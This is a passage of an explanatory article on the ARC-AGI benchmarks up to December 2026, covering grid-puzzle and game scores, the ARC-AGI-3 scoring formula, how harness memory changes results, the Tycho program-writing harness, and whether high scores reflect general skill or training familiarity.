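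In December 2024, OpenAI's o3-preview scored over 75 per cent, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. o3-preview was a *reasoning model*, a language model trained to write out its reasoning at length before it answers. Such a model can propose a rule, compare it with the examples and try another. The 2020 winner also tested candidate rules, but it drew them from a library that people had written.

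The foundation released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. Its puzzles have rules that take several steps or depend on one another. People need an average of about 300 seconds per puzzle, compared with 30 for ARC-AGI-1. The table combines the contest results with current scores from ARC Prize's *Results* page.

| Date | System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Contest winner, hand-written search | about 20% | – |
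| 2024 | Contest entry, test-time training | 53.5% | – |
| December 2024 | o3-preview, reasoning model | over 75% | – |
| 2025 | Contest winner, practice on synthetic puzzles and test-time training | – | 24% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 97.5% | 92.5% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% |
| December 2026 | Contest winner, Fields Model | – | 91.25% |

The rows don't all use the same hidden puzzles, and contest entries, unlike companies' models, have to run offline on limited hardware. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams in the latest contest passed the Grand Prize threshold of 85 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. According to EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026), the prize went to Yi-Chia Chen, who built Fields Model.

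Learned solvers can be small. ARC Prize gave a 2025 award to CompressARC, a network that trains only on the puzzle it has to solve. It solved roughly 20 to 34 per cent of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, at least matching the 2020 winner's score, but only about 4 per cent of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Another small network, with 7 million parameters, solved about 45 per cent of ARC-AGI-1 and 8 per cent of ARC-AGI-2.

Some recent entries have returned to explicit programs. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an offline system in which copies of a language model write programs that transform the grids, test them and revise the answers. The system scored 87.22 per cent on the contest's public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. Its programs are as explicit as the chains of 2020, but a learned model can write operations that no one thought to put in a library.

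### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, depending on the game. Nothing explains what the keys do or how to win. The game waits for each move, so speed doesn't matter. Each game has at least six levels, and the later levels combine mechanics from earlier ones.

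The foundation set up a small studio to invent the games. To check their novelty, it treated two games as probably too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half the combined length of two separate solutions. Testers also ran random play to make sure that random moves would rarely complete a level beyond the first. There are 25 public games and 110 hidden ones. The hidden games are harder and deliberately use different mechanics. Half of them are for testing companies' models, and half are for the contest.

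Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them completed it on their first attempt. The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games therefore doesn't mean that a typical person can solve them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game records that the average tester would score 48 per cent on the public set.

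The score for a completed level depends on how many actions the player needed:

S = min(1.15, (h/a)²)

Here a is the player's number of actions and h is the human baseline, roughly the median among the people who completed that level. A player who matches the baseline scores 100 per cent on the level, one who needs twice as many actions scores 25 per cent, and one who needs ten times as many scores 1 per cent. Level 2 counts twice as much as level 1, level 3 three times as much, and so on. In a game with six levels the weights add up to 21, so a player who completes the first three at the baseline and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/21, or 29 per cent. Using twice as many actions on those three levels would lower the score to 7 per cent.

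The foundation counts actions as a proxy for the experience term in Chollet's formula. The count covers only experience within the game, so it excludes everything a model learned in training and its reasoning between moves.

### Exploring every move

A contest held in July and August 2025, before the full release, used three public games and three hidden ones. Blind Squirrel, which came second with 6.71 per cent, used *graph exploration*. This method builds a graph in which each distinct frame is a point and each action is an arrow to the frame that follows. The program keeps a list of untried actions and heads for the nearest one. This avoids repetition and requires no understanding of the game.

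A graph of frames has two weaknesses. Two frames can look identical even though a hidden counter or off-screen object gives the same move different results. Clicking games also offer too many options, because a player can click any of 4,096 cells, which makes about 69 billion three-click sequences.

The winner, StochasticGoose from the research company Tufa Labs, scored 12.58 per cent. It used reinforcement learning to train a network that predicted which actions would change the frame, so it wasted fewer moves on actions that did nothing. Learning evidently made exploration more efficient, but there were only three hidden games, so the gap between the two programs could partly be luck. The foundation considers both programs forms of search that relied on chance to find a winning combination.

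Evgenii Rudakov and colleagues also published a graph exploration method that needs no training. Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati (2026) note in *Tycho* that its results cover only the preview games. They are therefore not directly comparable with scores on the full set. The scoring puts such methods at a disadvantage, because a program that completes a level only after trying most of the possible moves gets very little credit.

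Language models did no better at first, and the best scored about half a per cent on the full set in March 2026. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recordings of two later models, which scored 0.43 and 0.18 per cent. According to a summary by Lehmann and colleagues, the models noticed the effect of a single action but missed the general rule, completed a level without learning anything they could use in the next, or mistook the game for a familiar one. The last error shows that knowledge from training can hurt performance when a new task resembles an old one.

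### Eight months of records

Every model plays through a *harness*, software that passes it the frames, sends back its moves and controls what it can remember. In the foundation's standard harness, all models get the same short instructions, beginning "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win," and can carry forward only the notes they write. The *provider adapter*, which the foundation introduced in September 2026, also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

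The table lists, in order, the standard-harness records on the hidden games reserved for companies' models. Most of these records come from a list that Lehmann and colleagues compiled from the foundation's leaderboard on 22 November 2026.

| Model | Released | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | before the games | 0.51% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.78% | – |
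| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.16% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.95% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 81.2% | 97.7% |

GPT-6.2 Astra later scored 100 per cent with the adapter. According to Faisal, it scored 70.3 per cent with the standard harness, so Claude Fable 5.2 still holds the record with that harness.

The two columns differ because of memory. OpenAI found that the standard harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every move and cut off the oldest part of the history when it grew too long, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the history raised its score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent and reduced its output to a sixth of what it had been. A language model retains what it learns during play only in its notes and reasoning, so it loses that learning if the harness deletes them.

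ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* provides further evidence that memory matters. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7 per cent with the adapter even without extended reasoning, but never more than 62.7 per cent with the standard harness at any setting. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, although the two scores came from different harnesses. The rise between those models was still very large on the standard harness, from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent.

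The foundation told The Decoder that it keeps a common harness to make comparisons between companies fair. That is reasonable, but the adapter is closer to how people use these models. It is also closer to the human test in one respect, because human players also kept their thoughts between moves.

With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. It cost roughly $340 a game. Two months later, GPT-6.2 Sol scored 97.4 per cent at about $27 a game. The human testers earned about $13 for each game they attempted and $5 more for each one they completed.

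### How Tycho writes down the rules of a game

Tycho is a harness in which a language model can express its understanding of a game as a program. It works as follows:

1. Tycho saves every frame and action.
2. The model writes a Python program with four functions. They set up the state of a level, calculate how an action changes it, draw the resulting frame, and decide whether the player has won, lost or can continue.
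3. Tycho runs the program on the actions already taken and compares the frames it draws with the real ones.
4. A search algorithm looks inside the program for a sequence of actions that leads to a win.
5. The model plays that sequence in the real game. If a frame differs from the prediction, the model can repair the program and plan again.

In the game ka59, the player must place coloured pieces in matching sockets, and pistons can push the pieces past barriers. GPT-5.6 Sol had written a program that assumed every piston extends downwards. A search of all 6,888 states the program could reach found no way to win the sixth level. The model then guessed that a piston extends away from the surface it is mounted on, and tested the guess with moves that were useful anyway. It finished the level in 45 actions, compared with a human baseline of 132.

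Unlike the SAIL-ON hybrid HYDRA, Tycho lets the model rewrite any part of the program, including what counts as an object. The program's rules are as explicit as XCON's, but a learned model wrote them during the game. Tycho as a whole is a hybrid because people designed the recording, testing and search around the model.

Lehmann and colleagues compared four ways of using such programs on the 25 public games, all with Claude Opus 4.8.

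| Who writes or repairs the program | Score | Predictions that matched the next frame |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody, the model reasons directly | 79.07 | – |
| The playing model, when it wants to | 85.36 | 13.9% |
| A second copy of the model, on request | 88.49 | 16.2% |
| A second copy, automatically after errors | 83.07 | 88.1% |

Automatic repair produced by far the most accurate programs but not the best play. One reason is that a program can describe how everything moves and still have the wrong goal. In the game sk48, the version with repairs on request reproduced the movements it had observed, guessed several possible goals and planned a route to each, but it took 314 actions without completing a level. However, each version played the games only once, and only the difference between repairs on request and direct reasoning held up when Lehmann and colleagues varied the mix of games.

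### What a perfect score means

With Claude Opus 5, Tycho scored 100.00 on the public games in July 2026. It completed all 183 levels in 6,641 actions, 61 per cent fewer than the human baselines. The system can work out unexplained rules and use them efficiently. Tycho also scored 100.00 with GPT-5.6 Sol, although its developers had worked only with Anthropic's models until then.

A system can score 100 without playing perfectly, because a fast level can earn up to 115 per cent and make up for a slower one. The shortest known solutions need only 5,499 actions in total. Tycho's developers used five of the 25 games during development, and they told the model about features common in these games, such as bars that show remaining lives or time. The result therefore doesn't show how Tycho would do on games its developers had never seen.

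The ARC Prize Foundation has shown that such preparation can transfer badly. It hired researchers to build harnesses for three public games, then tested the harnesses on other games. With one of them, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game but stayed at 0 on another game.

A second experiment suggests that the best models no longer need explicit programs to do well on the public set. In November, Lehmann and colleagues tested four newer models, with three runs for each version of the harness. Every combination of model and harness averaged at least 98.68, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100.00 without writing a program to model the game. The two OpenAI models still used 2 to 6 per cent fewer actions with programs. The two Claude models almost never wrote programs unless the harness started the process automatically. When it did, they used 6 to 14 per cent fewer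 actions at about three times the cost. All four models came out after the public games, and Lehmann and colleagues could not check whether the games were in the models' training data.

### General skill or a familiar format?

The rise from 0.51 to 81.2 per cent in eight months could mean that models have become much better at handling novelty, or that developers have made them familiar with this kind of task.

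There is good evidence that models were familiar with the first two versions. The data files for the grid puzzles use numbers for colours, such as 3 for green and 6 for magenta. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, its instructions mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor this code, but the model's reasoning matched the numbers to the right colours. Its training data therefore probably included many puzzles like these. A developer can also have a model invent similar puzzles, check its solutions automatically and train on the successful ones, perhaps by the million. The hidden puzzles then remain secret but no longer differ much from the training data. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's report on that year's contest, concluded that the reasoning of leading models was still limited by the knowledge in their training.

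Success with the grid puzzles also did not carry over to the games. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 scored 92.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 but 7.78 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. In November, Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7 and 2.55 per cent on the same tests. The gap could be because training had prepared these models for one format. But the games also require exploration and a long memory, which grid puzzles do not, and the standard harness made GPT-5.6 Sol's memory worse.

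The scores on hidden games are the best evidence for general skill. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 4.79 per cent on the public games and 1.52 per cent on the hidden ones, which could be because the public games were familiar or because the hidden ones were harder. With the adapter, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent on both. Memorised solutions to the public games can't explain its score on the hidden games, because those have different mechanics. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize attributed Claude Opus 5's record to stronger logical reasoning that let it explore and plan more independently. GPT-6 Astra invented a compact notation for each game to keep track of objects and plans, which suggests it was building a model of the rules during play.

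The offline contest supports the same conclusion with far fewer resources. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track in December 2026 with 72.56 per cent on hidden games. Frieder's entry scored 75.56 per cent on the public leaderboard, using one graphics processor for nine hours. It recorded confirmed rules and rejected guesses in files, and it was not trained on the test games. But its builders designed it for the contest's format, so its score does not measure how well a system handles tasks that its developers did not anticipate either.

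The leading models can therefore solve games whose rules they have not seen, at least when the game is small, waits for each move and always responds the same way. Companies don't disclose how many similar games they used in training, so it is unknown how efficiently the models acquired this ability. Chollet's formula divides by that experience, and without that number, a score of 100 per cent could reflect either efficient learning or a great deal of practice.

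ARC Prize calls GPT-6 Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalisation but does not claim it amounts to human-level general intelligence. The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas. The most informative scores will come from models that finished training before anyone outside the foundation saw the format.
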